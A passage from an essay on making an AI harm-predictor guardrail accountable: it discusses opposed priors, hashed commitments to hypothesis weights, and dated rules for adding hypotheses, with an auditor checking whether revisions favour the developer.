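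The FDA's draft describes another use for opposed priors. A sceptical prior makes it harder to stop a trial early because the drug seems to work, and an enthusiastic one makes it harder to stop early because the drug seems to fail. Similarly, the two sides could agree in advance, without agreeing on a prior, that the regulator would allow the bacterium's release only if the probability of harm was below 1% under the environmental group's prior. Ten undamaged plots at 10 grams would lower the group's probability from 90% to 0.9%.

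A group that wanted to delay the release could choose odds of 10³⁰ to 1, which would raise the number of plots to 107. It could also give T1 a prior of zero, which no number of plots could overcome. A cap of 100 to 1 would limit the requirement to 14 plots, but somebody would have to justify the cap. This approach also requires an opponent with the money and expertise to take part, and some harms fall on people whom no organisation represents.

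Whatever the regulator decides, it can publish the answer under each prior. This takes little work if the predictor keeps explicit weights for its hypotheses, because anyone can recalculate the answer. A network that absorbs its prior during training might need a separate training run for each party.

### Dated rules for revision

A commitment cannot list hypotheses that nobody has thought of, so it needs a procedure for adding them later. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, each predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and observations made after its release can be used only in a later training run, as part of a larger dataset. A developer could add new hypotheses when the dataset is expanded and register a new hash for each version.

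The rule should set the weight of a new hypothesis so that whoever proposes it can't choose the weight. For example, variants of an existing hypothesis could share that hypothesis's weight. Adding ten variants of T1 would then leave the probability of harm at 50% instead of lowering it to 8%. A new mechanism has no existing weight to share, so it could take some from the catch-all according to a formula in the original commitment.

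Waiting for the next version could be dangerous if the new hypothesis predicts harm. Until then, the developer could run a provisional version that includes the hypothesis alongside the current one, and the guardrail could use the higher of the two harm estimates. A competitor might exploit this by inventing a hypothesis to block a product, so the rule would need a deadline for the developer to accept or reject each proposal. If the developer also kept old versions available, an auditor could use the sign test to check whether the revisions tended to move answers in the developer's favour.
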